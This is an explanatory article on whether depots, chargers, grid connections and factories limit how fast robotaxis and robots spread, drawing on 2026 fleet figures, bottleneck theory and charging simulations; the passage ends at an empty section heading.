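# Physical infrastructure as the limit on how fast robots and self-driving vehicles spread

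## Robots and driverless vehicles in late 2026, and the claim about infrastructure

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, a warehouse robot or a humanoid. It turns readings from cameras and other sensors into movement, such as turning a steering wheel or closing a gripper on a box. Much of its software, like a chatbot's, uses neural networks trained on large quantities of data. But somebody also has to build the machine, supply it with electricity, repair it and fit it to the place where it works. People in the industry disagree about how much those tasks limit the spread of robots and driverless cars, however good the software becomes.

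Most of the argument concerns robotaxis, warehouse robots and humanoids. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, within an area its operator has approved. The approved area is part of the definition, and it varies a good deal. Waymo, the subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, covered about 350 square miles of greater Phoenix in September 2026 but only about 50 in Dallas, according to the breakdown of Bloomberg's figures by Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

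A warehouse robot moves, stores, sorts or picks goods inside a building its operator controls. Many are low wheeled units that carry shelves or pallets to a person who picks the items. Others are arms that lift parcels at a fixed station. A warehouse robot's task is easier than a robotaxi's in one respect, because the operator decides who may walk on the floor and where the shelves stand.

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. This shape is appealing because workplaces are already designed for people. A robot that can climb stairs and hold ordinary tools could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

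### How software spreads, and how machines do

A software improvement can reach every machine that runs it almost at once. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two faults that led Waymo to recall 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire US fleet, in November 2026. Some cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand, and Waymo had corrected this in software before it filed the recall notice. Cars had also driven into freeway lanes closed for construction eleven times between the start of October and 9 November, without a collision or injury. Waymo had no remedy for that by the end of the month, so it stopped offering freeway trips nationwide, a change that reached the fleet as quickly as the software fix had.

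A new car takes longer. Waymo built its earlier fleet on the Jaguar I-Pace, which Jaguar stopped making in December 2024. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, recounts that the company turned mainly to an electric van from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr and planned to import a total of 5,100 by the end of 2026. Each van has to be built in China and shipped overseas. Technicians then add computers and sensors, including lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The van also needs a depot for charging, cleaning, inspection and repairs in the city where it will work, and the electricity utility has to connect that depot to enough power. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, points out that workers at the depot still vacuum the cars and plug them in, and that remote staff have to help cars out of traffic jams.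 An operator that wants twice as many cars in twice as many cities has to repeat nearly all of this work.

Warehouse robots also need a level enough floor and racking that suits them, and if the building is already in use, the owner has to keep orders moving while contractors change it. Humanoids should need fewer changes to the building, if they work as hoped, but they are more demanding to manufacture because each one contains dozens of powered joints.

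### The fleets in late 2026

Some published counts of robots and driverless vehicles cover all the machines in existence, while others cover one year's production. Vehicle operators also differ in whether they report the number of cars, the number of cities they serve or the distance driven.

DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. The newest count is the 4,488 vehicles in the November recall. A recall covers every vehicle with the affected system, so that number would include cars being repaired or tested as well as cars carrying paying passengers.

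The cars are spread very unevenly. Herger's list has more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, together about two-thirds of the roughly 3,800 he counted at the start of September. Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo opened to the public that same day, had dozens each. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 cities after those launches; it is 15 if San José counts separately from San Francisco. A city in that total may have only a few dozen cars on 50 square miles.

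Stumpf reports that Waymo provides more than half a million paid rides a week, or about 18 per car per day if all 4,000 cars were working. California's regulator publishes firmer numbers for the state, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. California alone therefore supplies roughly 70% of the national total. Herger's title refers to a much higher estimate of about four million rides a month nationwide, which he reached by scaling up a figure of 1.4 million for the San Francisco Bay Area. This estimate is hard to believe, because if the Bay Area accounted for 1.4 million of California's 1.53 million rides, the 900 cars in Los Angeles would have averaged fewer than five rides a day each.

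China has several operators of comparable size. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide reported more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October in its equivalent filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). About 600 of them were in the Middle East. WeRide's larger figure of about 4,100 covers all its highly automated vehicles, including buses and street sweepers. In China, each WeRide robotaxi completed an average of 21 orders a day, close to the rough figure for Waymo. Pony AI and WeRide together had more robotaxis than Waymo, though a company's fleet total can include cars that are still in testing and have never carried a paying passenger.

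Baidu, the Chinese search company, publicises the reach of its Apollo Go service more than the size of its fleet. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that the service covered 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter. Those cities include London and Hong Kong, where Baidu was testing and not yet selling driverless rides. As a rough comparison, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in California alone in the same three months.

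Tesla is the hardest company to classify. It began autonomous rides only in 2025 and, in Stumpf's judgement, is not close to Waymo's scale. The service opened in Austin that June with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car, so any count of Tesla's robotaxis depends on whether a car with a monitor on board is considered driverless.

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, across more than 300 sites. That is about a hundred times the combined robotaxi fleets of Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide, though Amazon's figure is older than the fleet figures and covers many types of machine, from shelf carriers to sorting arms.

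The usual figure for humanoid robots is annual output. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They warn against reading much into that rate, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. They also estimate that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, a number that was doubling only every eight years, and about 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

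### The weak and strong forms of the claim

The claim about infrastructure comes in two versions, which people often run together. In its weak form, the claim is that physical inputs slow deployment. Vehicles, parts, chargers, depots, maps and repair staff are all costly and slow to arrange, and if operators could have more of them tomorrow, with exactly the same AI, more machines would be at work. Waymo's launches in September fit this easily. Compton reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, cities where the company had only dozens of cars apiece. (Signing up costs nothing, so the queue overstates demand, but probably not by enough to close that gap.)

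The strong form of the claim goes much further. It says that physical inputs set the speed of deployment regardless of how capable the model is. Suppose every Waymo car received software tonight that never made a driving error. The weak form allows the fleet to grow faster as a result, because regulators might approve new areas sooner, freeways would reopen, more people would want to ride, and the company could justify ordering more cars. The strong form implies that about as many cars would be on the road a year from now as there would have been without the new software.

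An intermediate position, easily mistaken for the strong form, is that AI capability sets the pace for now and physical inputs will set it once the AI is good enough. Denain and Rivière frame their study this way. They suppose that robots have become able to do most manual work and ask how quickly factories could build them. Software can spread almost instantly, they point out, but every robot has to be manufactured, so production would lag even if capabilities jumped overnight. Their study is very useful for forecasting the years after such a jump, but it gives no reason to think that factories are limiting the spread of humanoids now.

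### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Reporters have stated the strong form of the claim most bluntly. Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* presents the next phase of driverless cars as depending on land, electricity and logistics rather than better AI. In support, it quotes two people who run depots. Ming Maa is chief executive of Moove AV, which manages Waymo's cars in Phoenix, and Brett Hauser heads Voltera, which builds charging sites for robotaxi companies. Hauser says it is difficult to find urban sites with the right zoning and a route to enough power. His work puts him in a good position to know, but he also has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells such sites.

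The argument about humanoids also comes from someone with a business interest in it. Nate Evans argues in a column that scaling robots is a factory problem more than an AI problem, because few manufacturers can make good actuators (the powered joints, each a motor with its gearing, sensors and electronics) and new capacity takes years to build. Evans cofounded a business that helps companies source manufactured parts and now runs the AI arm of MISUMI, the Japanese components supplier that bought it. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* discusses his column and notes this connection. It goes further than Evans does, arguing that the rare earth magnets inside the motors are the tighter limit, since China has about 90% of the capacity to process them.

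Denain and Rivière, who have no depots or gearboxes to sell, accept much of the claim that infrastructure limits how fast robots spread. They estimate that new factories take at least six to nine months even in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. But they also give two of the better reasons to doubt the claim. First, they find that most robot components are not in short supply. Even the scarcest, the precision gearboxes in the joints, would already allow about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them went to humanoids, about thirty times what manufacturers built in 2025. Second, they observe that most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work, so ability and demand also limit how fast they spread.

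John Casesa, an investment banker at Guggenheim Securities, told Axios that robotaxi infrastructure had more capital available than companies to invest in, and that investors wanted to see a profitable business first. If he is right, some depots have not been built because nobody has yet shown that they would be profitable, and better AI could change that.

Hubbard's California figures raise the possibility that Waymo has at times had more than enough cars. It drove 18% more miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Dead miles, the miles a robotaxi drives without a passenger, rose from 41.1% to 47.9% of the total. Hubbard says the fleet may have grown faster than demand. Waymo may instead have been sending cars into new territory before opening it to riders, or distributing them poorly while its freeway service was only partly back, and he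 says the data aren't enough to tell which. The timing suggests that the loss of freeway service may have contributed to the dip in rides. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week over July and August, then jumped to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned.

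## What it means for one constraint to set the pace

The pacing constraint is the input that would speed up deployment most at a given moment if more of it were available, and it can change from one month to the next. In the summer of 2026, Waymo drove more miles in California but gave fewer rides, so cars were probably not the pacing constraint on its service there.

A short formula captures the idea for a robotaxi fleet:

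active cars = min(cars built, charging capacity, service capacity, prepared territory, permits, demand, adequate software)

Every term is a number of cars. Charging capacity is the number that the chargers can keep running, prepared territory is the number that can work in the area the operator has mapped and tested, and demand is the number that riders would keep busy at the current fare. Software is harder to express this way, but it can stand for the number of cars the operator can safely run without drivers, which is zero if the software is not good enough. "Min" means the smallest term. If an operator has 400 cars and chargers for 200, then 200 cars work, and buying another hundred does not raise that number.

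Economists call this a fixed-proportions or Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who used it to model industries. A factory with forty wheels and three steering wheels can make only three cars, and more wheels would not help. *Resource competition and technological diversity* gives a general formula, in which the amount of each input is divided by the amount needed for one unit of output, and output equals the smallest result. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the economy's weak links.

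The weak form of the infrastructure claim is true if cars, charging, service or territory is the smallest term in the formula today. The strong form also requires the physical terms to stay the same when the software improves. If investors build depots because the software has improved, the charging and service terms rise too, and the strong form fails even though depots had been scarce.

### A worked example

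In a hypothetical city, an operator has 400 cars, 25 charger slots, 10 service bays and 50 square miles of mapped area. Each car needs two hours of charging a day and each slot is in use 16 hours a day, so one slot supports eight cars. Each car also needs half an hour a day in a bay for cleaning and inspection. Crews work the bays 15 hours a day, so one bay supports 30 cars. Riders keep about seven cars busy per square mile. The regulator allows 600 cars, and the software is good enough throughout the mapped area.

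| Change | Cars built | Charging supports | Service supports | Territory supports | Active cars | Pacing constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 200 | 300 | 350 | 200 | Charger slots |
| 25 more charger slots | 400 | 400 | 300 | 350 | 300 | Service bays |
| 5 more service bays | 400 | 400 | 450 | 350 | 350 | Mapped area |
| 30 more square miles | 400 | 400 | 450 | 560 | 400 | Cars and charger slots together |

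Doubling the charger slots increases the active fleet by only half, because the service bays can handle only 300 cars. If the operator had started with the map, it would have paid for 30 square miles and still had 200 active cars. By the last row, cars and charger slots limit the fleet equally, so adding only one of them does not increase it. If the operator then buys 100 cars and 13 slots, the fleet grows to 450 and the service bays are the pacing constraint again.

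### How fixed the proportions are

The formula assumes that an operator cannot make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. This assumption is more realistic over months than over decades. *Global supply chains amplify economic costs of future extreme heat risk* uses a Leontief function because extreme heat tends to come in short spells, when firms cannot easily replace a missing supply.

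In *Electric Vehicle Fleet and Charging Infrastructure Planning*, Varma, Castro and Maguluri (2023) calculate how far cars and chargers can substitute for each other. Suppose a fleet serves 1,000 trips an hour and the average trip lasts 15 minutes, so 250 cars are carrying riders at any moment. If a car has to charge for six minutes per hour of driving, another 25 are plugged in, and the operator needs at least 275 cars and 25 chargers. It also needs extra cars and chargers because cars spend time driving to riders and to chargers. Only these extras can substitute for each other, because adding chargers shortens the drive to the nearest one and lets the fleet run with fewer cars. The number of extra cars grows more slowly than demand, between its square root and its two-thirds power. In a large fleet they are therefore a small share of the total, and the minimum number of cars is close to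 a fixed multiple of demand.

The number of chargers is a less rigid limit than the number of cars, because chargers differ in speed and location. Dai, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation*, simulated 300 robotaxis using trip records from Manhattan. The operator earned about as much with fifteen chargers concentrated in Midtown as with thirty spread evenly across the island. Faster chargers also partly made up for having fewer of them. The benefit of adding chargers faded gradually, and sooner for small fleets, so the switch from one pacing constraint to the next is smoother than in the table. Location probably matters even more for real fleets, because operators often rely on one or a few central depots, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), and a car with a low battery may have to leave a busy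 district early to reach one.

### Ceilings, lead times and costs

People use the word "bottleneck" for a ceiling, a lead time or a cost, which have different effects on a forecast.

A ceiling is the most units a given supply can support, such as the 200 cars that 25 charger slots could keep running in the invented city. A ceiling slows deployment only when deployment gets close to it. The current output of precision gearboxes limits how many humanoids can be built, but manufacturers are too far below that ceiling to be held back by it.

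A lead time is the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it, and it determines how long a limit on capacity lasts. If a manufacturer can double its output of a part in a month, a shortage of that part hardly matters to a five-year forecast. Even a long lead time may never delay an operator that orders early enough.

An expensive input does not cap the number of units an operator can have, but each unit has to earn back its price, so the service is worth running in fewer cities. In the formula, a high cost reduces demand because the operator has to charge a higher fare.

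### Steps in series and in parallel

The minimum formula describes a single moment. To find out how long an expansion will take, a planner also needs to know which steps can happen at the same time.

Suppose the operator in the invented city expands from 200 active cars to 400. The utility needs 14 months for energization (connecting the depot to the grid and supplying the requested power), and contractors then need three months to install the chargers. The service bays take six months to build. Mapping, testing and approval of the new territory together take nine months. If the operator starts everything at once, the expansion takes 17 months, the length of the longest chain, which is energization followed by charger installation. Finishing the map three months sooner would not shorten it. If the operator does one thing after another, the expansion takes 32 months, and saving a month on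 any step shortens it by a month.

Planners call the longest chain the critical path. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described how to find it with a computer. Their method computes the earliest and latest times each job can start without delaying the project. A job is critical if the two times are the same. For other jobs, the gap between them is the total float, which the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide, *Ten Best Practices*, defines as the time a job can slip before the project's estimated finish date slips too. In the invented city, the territory work has eight months of float.

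They tested the method on a plan for a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of 156 items that the builders were waiting for, seven were critical, and the company's usual schedulers had left three of those seven off their own list of critical deliveries. The computer's schedule was two months shorter at no extra cost, and another two months could have been cut for only 1% more in direct costs, because just a few jobs had to go faster. DuPont did not run the project from that schedule, so these savings were only projected. It did use the method for maintenance shutdowns at its Louisville works, where the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93. That professional schedulers missed three of the seven critical deliveries for their own company's plant is a good reason to be careful with executives' statements about what is holding their industry back.

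Spending more money can shorten many jobs, but only down to a minimum that Kelley and Walker call the crash duration. In *The origins of CPM*, Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall from their first attempts to model the problem that shortening one job also makes others critical. If the utility in the invented city finished in four months instead of 14, the charging work would take seven months and the nine months of territory work would become the critical path. Cutting ten months from the utility's work would therefore save the operator only eight months.

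### How to tell which constraint binds

Outsiders rarely see an operator's plans, so they have to infer the pacing constraint from its effects. Development economists have the same problem when they try to identify what limits a country's growth. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) tests for a shortage of skills using four signals adapted from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). If an input is binding, its price should be high, investment should rise when more of it becomes available, firms should be trying to get around the shortage, and businesses that need little of it should be doing better than those that need a lot. Idle stock and queues are also useful signs.

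Idle machines are often the easiest sign to interpret. Parked cars with flat batteries suggest a shortage of chargers, while clean, charged cars sitting unused suggest a lack of demand, territory or permits. Queues are more ambiguous. The sign-ups in Waymo's new cities suggest that demand was not the limiting constraint there, but a waiting list would look the same whether the company lacked cars, chargers or cleaners.

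The busiest part of a system may not be the one that limits its output. At Toyota's research laboratories, Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2003), in *Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods for AGV Systems*, simulated a small factory in which three driverless carts carried parts between three machines. The factory finished a part every 80.5 seconds. The second machine looked like the bottleneck because it was active 80% of the time, against 66% for the carts. Queue lengths couldn't identify the bottleneck, because there was room for only one part before and after each machine. The researchers then improved each input in turn. Cutting the second machine's time per part from 60 seconds to 40 reduced the factory's time per part by one second, while doubling the carts' speed reduced it by eleven.

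The carts had capacity to spare on paper. Their round trip took about 159 seconds, so three of them could have delivered a part every 53 seconds, faster than the second machine could work. But they could not overtake one another, and a breakdown at one machine held up the carts behind it. In a system this tightly linked, the minimum formula gives only an upper limit on output, and the input with the lowest calculated capacity may be the wrong one to expand. However, Thurer et al. (2021), in *Bottleneck Detection in High-variety Make-to-Order Shops with Complex Routings*, which Roser co-authored, found that how busy an input was gave the best guide to momentary bottlenecks in simulated workshops that made varied products to order, although the answer it gave was unstable.

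A price premium is good evidence of a shortage when buyers can bid for the input. Santos and Hani warn that subsidies and rationing can make observed prices meaningless, and that analysts then have to estimate a shadow price, which is what a buyer would pay for one more unit if it could get one. Grid connections are a likely case because a utility does not normally sell its next connection to the highest bidder, so a shortage would lead to long waits rather than high prices.

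Spending shows what a company expects to run short of, which may not be what it lacks now, because it has to order items with long lead times early. Comparing businesses that need more of an input with those that need less can also mislead. Wheeled robots, which need few precision gearboxes, sell in the tens of millions, while humanoids sell in the thousands. That is what we would expect if gearboxes were holding back robots, but also if robot vacuum cleaners work and most humanoids are not yet useful.

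The most convincing test of whether one input sets the pace is to see what happened when it became more plentiful and the others stayed about the same. Waymo's California rides jumped as its cars returned to the freeways, which comes close to such a test. But the season also changed, and the company may have moved cars around, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Hard cases

Suppose a city has too few depots because no developer would build one until driverless cars had proved themselves. Depots are the pacing constraint today, since one more would put more cars to work, but three years ago the constraint would have been the software, or investors' doubts about it. A claim about the pacing constraint therefore needs a date and a time horizon. Santos and Hani face the same difficulty with education, because people may have little schooling when few jobs reward it. They look at wages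 and unemployment together. A high wage premium for graduates and low graduate unemployment suggest a real shortage, while a low premium and high unemployment suggest weak demand. For depots, the equivalent evidence would be rents and vacancies. High rents and full sites would suggest that depots are scarce, while low rents and empty sites would support the banker John Casesa's view that money is available but customers are lacking.

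An operator cannot raise a legal cap on fleet size by spending more. If a regulator allows 300 cars and every other limit is higher, the cap sets the pace, but it is not a physical constraint. It can easily look like one, because an operator limited to 300 cars has no reason to build a depot for 600. A visitor would find few chargers and might conclude that they were limiting the fleet.

A part can also be expensive without being scarce. For example, a sensor might cost as much as the rest of the car, but its supplier could ship any quantity at that price. The price test alone would wrongly identify the sensor as a ceiling. If a much larger order would neither raise the price nor lengthen the wait, the part adds to the cost of deployment but doesn't cap it. Making the part cheaper might still speed up deployment more than anything else, because the operator could then afford to serve cities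 that had not been worth entering.

A shortage of trained technicians can be a ceiling, a lead time or a cost, depending on the employer's options. If technicians work elsewhere and would move for higher pay, the shortage is a cost. If hardly anyone has the skills, it is a ceiling until more people are trained. Even a severe shortage may cause only a modest delay. One of Kelley and Walker's projects needed 27 mechanics and had only eight, yet it would have taken only about 20% longer, because planners could move less urgent jobs to times when the mechanics were free. Kelley and Walker had much more trouble when several projects shared the same people. A robotaxi company that opens five cities with one team of experienced technicians is in that position, and counting the staff in any one city would not reveal the shortage.

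## Charging: energy, depot sites and grid connections

The electricity a robotaxi fleet needs depends mainly on how far the cars drive and how much energy they use per mile. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, which is about 165 miles a day for each of the roughly 2,200 cars it had there in early September. Some of those cars were being repaired or tested, so a working car probably drives closer to 200.

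Energy use per mile is harder to estimate. The Jaguar I-Pace is rated at about 250 miles on a battery of roughly 90 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 0.35 kWh a mile, but that excludes the energy used by self-driving equipment. Dai and colleagues, who simulated a robotaxi fleet in Manhattan, assume that the computers and sensors use as much energy as driving does. On that assumption, a 65 kWh battery lasts only 130 miles, or 0.5 kWh a mile. The true figure varies with traffic, because the electronics keep drawing power when the car is stuck. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes how holiday gridlock in July 2026 completely drained some of Waymo's cars, which then blocked traffic for hours.

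A charger rarely delivers its rated power for a whole session, because a battery accepts less power as it fills. On the charging curve that Dai and colleagues use, a 75 kW charger takes about 44 minutes to bring a car from 20% to 80%, an average of 53 kW. The last 20% would take another 77 minutes, so it makes sense to send the car out at about 80% and free the plug.

The table combines these inputs for cars that drive 200 miles a day, assuming that each charger is busy 16 hours a day and that the depots' grid connections can supply every charger at full power at once.

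| | 1,000 cars, 0.35 kWh a mile | 1,000 cars, 0.5 kWh a mile | 20,000 cars, 0.35 kWh a mile | 20,000 cars, 0.5 kWh a mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per day | 70 MWh | 100 MWh | 1,400 MWh | 2,000 MWh |
| Average power | 2.9 MW | 4.2 MW | 58 MW | 83 MW |
| Chargers | 83 | 118 | 1,660 | 2,360 |
| Power with every charger running | 6.2 MW | 8.9 MW | 125 MW | 177 MW |

Waymo's target fleet of 20,000 cars would draw far less power on average than one large AI data centre. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest one operating, Colossus 2, had 946 MW of computing equipment. The robotaxis would average 6% to 9% of that, and less than a fifth with every charger running. The electricity is also fairly cheap. At the 39 cents per kWh that Dai and colleagues assume, each car would use $27 to $39 worth a day, or roughly $2 for each of its 18 or so rides. The difficult part is getting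 several megawatts to one address near the riders.

### Why a depot is hard to place

Brett Hauser of Voltera told Axios that a depot needs between 4 and 12 MW. By then, Voltera had built ten sites totaling 40 MW. On the table's figures, an average Voltera site of 4 MW could charge about 450 to 650 cars, and a 12 MW site could charge more than 1,000. If power were the only constraint, 11 to 44 depots would be enough for the whole fleet of 20,000.

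Operators need many more than that because of distance. Ming Maa of Moove AV says any "mid-tier market" needs four to six facilities, and compares them to the nodes of a Wi-Fi mesh network. At that rate Waymo would need 56 to 84 sites for the 14 cities it served in September, several of which had only dozens of cars.

Operators build several depots in a city to reduce dead miles, the distance cars drive without passengers. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, a study of battery-aware dispatching by Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, cites California data showing that Waymo's cars spent 44% of their driving time without passengers in late 2025. That share includes trips to pick up riders and moves to busier districts as well as trips to the depot. A rough calculation suggests that depot trips make up less than half of it. A car needs between one and three charging visits a day, depending on its battery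 and consumption. If the depot is five miles from the riders, those visits add about 10 to 30 miles to a day in which a car may drive nearly 90 miles empty. A second or third depot would still reduce each car's empty driving every day and return cars to service sooner.

In San Francisco, Waymo has relied mostly on a single depot on Toland Street, in the southeast of the city, while demand is highest around the Financial District. Operators would rather be closer to riders, but cities often don't allow vehicle depots on the nearest land, and the local grid may have no spare capacity there or where depots are allowed. Neighbours can also object. The Miami Herald describes a luxury condominium building in San Francisco where Waymo took over two floors of the garage and residents complain that the cars block the exits and honk late at night.

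Old industrial sites are one answer, because they already have large grid connections. The charging company Revel converted a former Pfizer complex in Brooklyn into a hub with 25 stalls. The site has 7 MW of power, enough for up to 280 kW at each stall. Few such buildings exist. Frank Reig, who founded Revel and now leads Voltera after the two companies merged, told Axios that an operator is looking at only a handful of sites in each market.

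The same article, Axios' *Robotaxi infrastructure draws investor rush*, reports that building the infrastructure for a new city takes three years or more because of zoning, permits and utility upgrades. Reig's account of scarcity comes from the same company as Hauser's, but investors seem to believe it. The private equity firms EQT and Global Infrastructure Partners backed the merger, and Uber plans to spend $100 million on depots in three cities.

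### Waiting for the utility

In September 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC 2024) set targets for the utility's part of the wait at the state's three large private utilities. Energization should take an average of 182 days from the customer's request, and no more than 335 days for any project under the rules written for electric-vehicle charging.

Those limits apply where the local grid already has enough capacity. If it does not, the maximum times are much longer:

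- 684 days, or nearly two years, for a new or upgraded circuit
- 1,021 days, or nearly three years, to upgrade a substation
- 3,242 days, or almost nine years, to build a new substation

A depot can easily fall into the slower group for grid connections. Utilities commonly distribute power on 12-kilovolt circuits, each carrying roughly 10 MW for all its customers. A 4 MW depot might fit on a circuit with spare capacity, but a 12 MW depot would need more than an entire circuit can carry. Two smaller depots may therefore open years earlier than one large depot, though the operator must then find, staff and equip two sites.

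Utilities can miss the CPUC's targets, which cover only the steps the utility controls, so city permits and the customer's own building work may add to the wait. The commission based the targets on five years of utility records and expected them to shorten the longest waits by up to 49%, which suggests that some customers had been waiting about twice as long as the targets allow. Utilities now have to report their actual times twice a year and explain the projects that ran late.

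Axios' figure of three years looks plausible for a depot that needs more grid capacity, if the circuit upgrade takes two years and permits and construction each take some months. It looks too long for a small site with power available, which could open in about a year.

Axios reports that companies compete for depot sites long before they announce a city. A launch that seems to have taken six months may have followed years of site work, so public launch dates are a poor guide to how long the infrastructure took. An operator that wants to expand faster, perhaps because its software has improved, cannot make up for site work it did not start years earlier.

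### Two simulations of where and when to charge

Dai and colleagues tested how much charger placement matters. They simulated 300 cars in Manhattan, which they divided into ten regions, using trip records from July 2022 scaled down to suit the fleet. Every five minutes, their program, Atomic-PPO, assigned each car in turn a trip, a move to another region, a charging session or no task. It had learned by trial and error which choices earned the most over many simulated days. With 3,000 chargers, far more than it could use, the fleet earned about $390,000 a day after electricity costs. This was 91% of a theoretical upper limit, so poor dispatching is unlikely to explain the results.

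With only ten chargers, one in each region, earnings fell to 68.3% of the unconstrained level. Fifteen chargers in a single Midtown region raised them to 98.6%. With fifteen in the residential regions of upper Manhattan, earnings were only about $280,000, not much better than with the ten spread evenly. Midtown works well because commuters' trips end there in the morning and start there in the evening, so cars pass through anyway and lose little time going to charge.

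In the same study, an operator with ten slow 30 kW chargers earned between $155,000 and $160,000 a day whether it had 200 cars or 350. With twenty 75 kW chargers, it earned $280,000 a day with 200 cars and $435,000 with 350.

They found a similar pattern for software. They compared Atomic-PPO with a simpler rule that takes the two cars nearest to a rider and sends the one with the fuller battery. For 300 cars, Atomic-PPO earned $55,000 a day more than the simpler rule with twenty 75 kW chargers, but only $10,000 more with ten 30 kW chargers. This gives limited support to the claim about infrastructure, since dispatching is only one part of a robotaxi's software.

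Manhattan is an unusually favourable place for so few chargers. Fifteen of them working around the clock at 53 kW could give each of 300 cars about 64 kWh a day, enough for less than 130 miles. Midtown is also one of the last places where an operator could expect to find a site and several megawatts. (The simulated chargers would need only about 1 MW, but a fleet of several thousand cars would need far more.)

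Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao assume the opposite, putting the depot in Queens because a large one near the centre of Manhattan's demand would be hard to build. Their model has 7,000 cars serving 64 Manhattan zones and uses trip records from 2025. Cars leave the depot at 80% charge, can drive for up to six hours and must return by the time their charge falls to 20%. Each depot visit takes an hour, including cleaning and safety checks. Even a car that never broke down would therefore spend at least a seventh of its time at the depot, not counting the drive there and back.

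In the most profitable plan, each zone has a battery threshold, and a car without passengers goes to charge when it falls below that level. Downtown, where fares are good and the depot is far away, cars stay until their batteries reach 20%. In uptown zones near the depot, they return with more charge left, because the trip is short and they give up less revenue. At night, when there are cars to spare, the thresholds in nine of the uptown zones rise by up to 17.5 percentage points. Cars with low batteries are best sent to wait near the depot, while fully charged cars can go downtown and work for hours.

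Compared with a plan that ignores battery levels until a car has to charge, the battery-aware plan raised profit by at least 10.5% in the evening peak, about $13,000 an hour, and by at least 30.1% overnight. Over a year the gain was roughly $64 million, or about $9,000 a car. Two simple rules of thumb captured 83% of the benefit. Real operators surely consider their cars' battery levels to some extent already, so Waymo would probably gain less than 10.5% by adopting the plan.

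Battery-aware dispatching was more valuable when the depot was farther from riders. Adding depots increased profit with or without it, but each extra depot helped much less than the one before. With six depots, battery-aware dispatching was still at least 2.5% ahead. The diminishing returns fit Maa's estimate that four to six sites are enough for a mid-sized market, although Manhattan is very different from such a market.

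Depot capacity had a stronger effect. With no limit, about 1,000 of the 7,000 cars were at the depot at any time. When the researchers limited the depot to about 910 cars (13% of the fleet), 4.5% of the fleet sat unused even in the evening peak, when the operator could not serve all the demand. A depot for 1,000 cars at a time would need something like 50 MW, about four times the highest figure in Hauser's range. A real fleet of 7,000 cars would have to spread its charging over several sites.

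### The dispute over San Diego's public chargers

An operator can use public chargers to open in a city before its own depots are ready. This has caused trouble in San Diego, where Waymo opened in September and expanded its territory on 27 October. *Waymo fleet crowds San Diego chargers, straining EV access* (Hsu, 2026) reports complaints from electric-car owners that large numbers of robotaxis were using public fast chargers and making other drivers queue. Local politicians called for closer oversight of autonomous vehicles.

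*28 New Fast EV Charging Stalls Launched In San Diego* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reports that the city had about 290 fast chargers in March 2026. Most of its 2,700 or so public chargers are slower. Waymo started there with only dozens of cars. If it had 100 by November, they would need 130 to 190 hours of fast charging a day, while 290 chargers offer almost 7,000. A fleet of that size should not overwhelm the city's chargers as a whole.

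The more likely explanation is that the cars used a few stations near the area they served and arrived at similar times. Ten robotaxis arriving together will fill an eight-stall station, even if many chargers are free across town. If so, Waymo could ease the problem by spreading out its cars or charging late at night, though it would then have more miles driven without passengers or fewer cars on the road. It would not have that option with thousands of cars. If politicians respond by restricting the use of public chargers, Waymo will need its own depots sooner, and slow grid connections will then limit how fast its fleet can grow.

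### Ways around a slow connection

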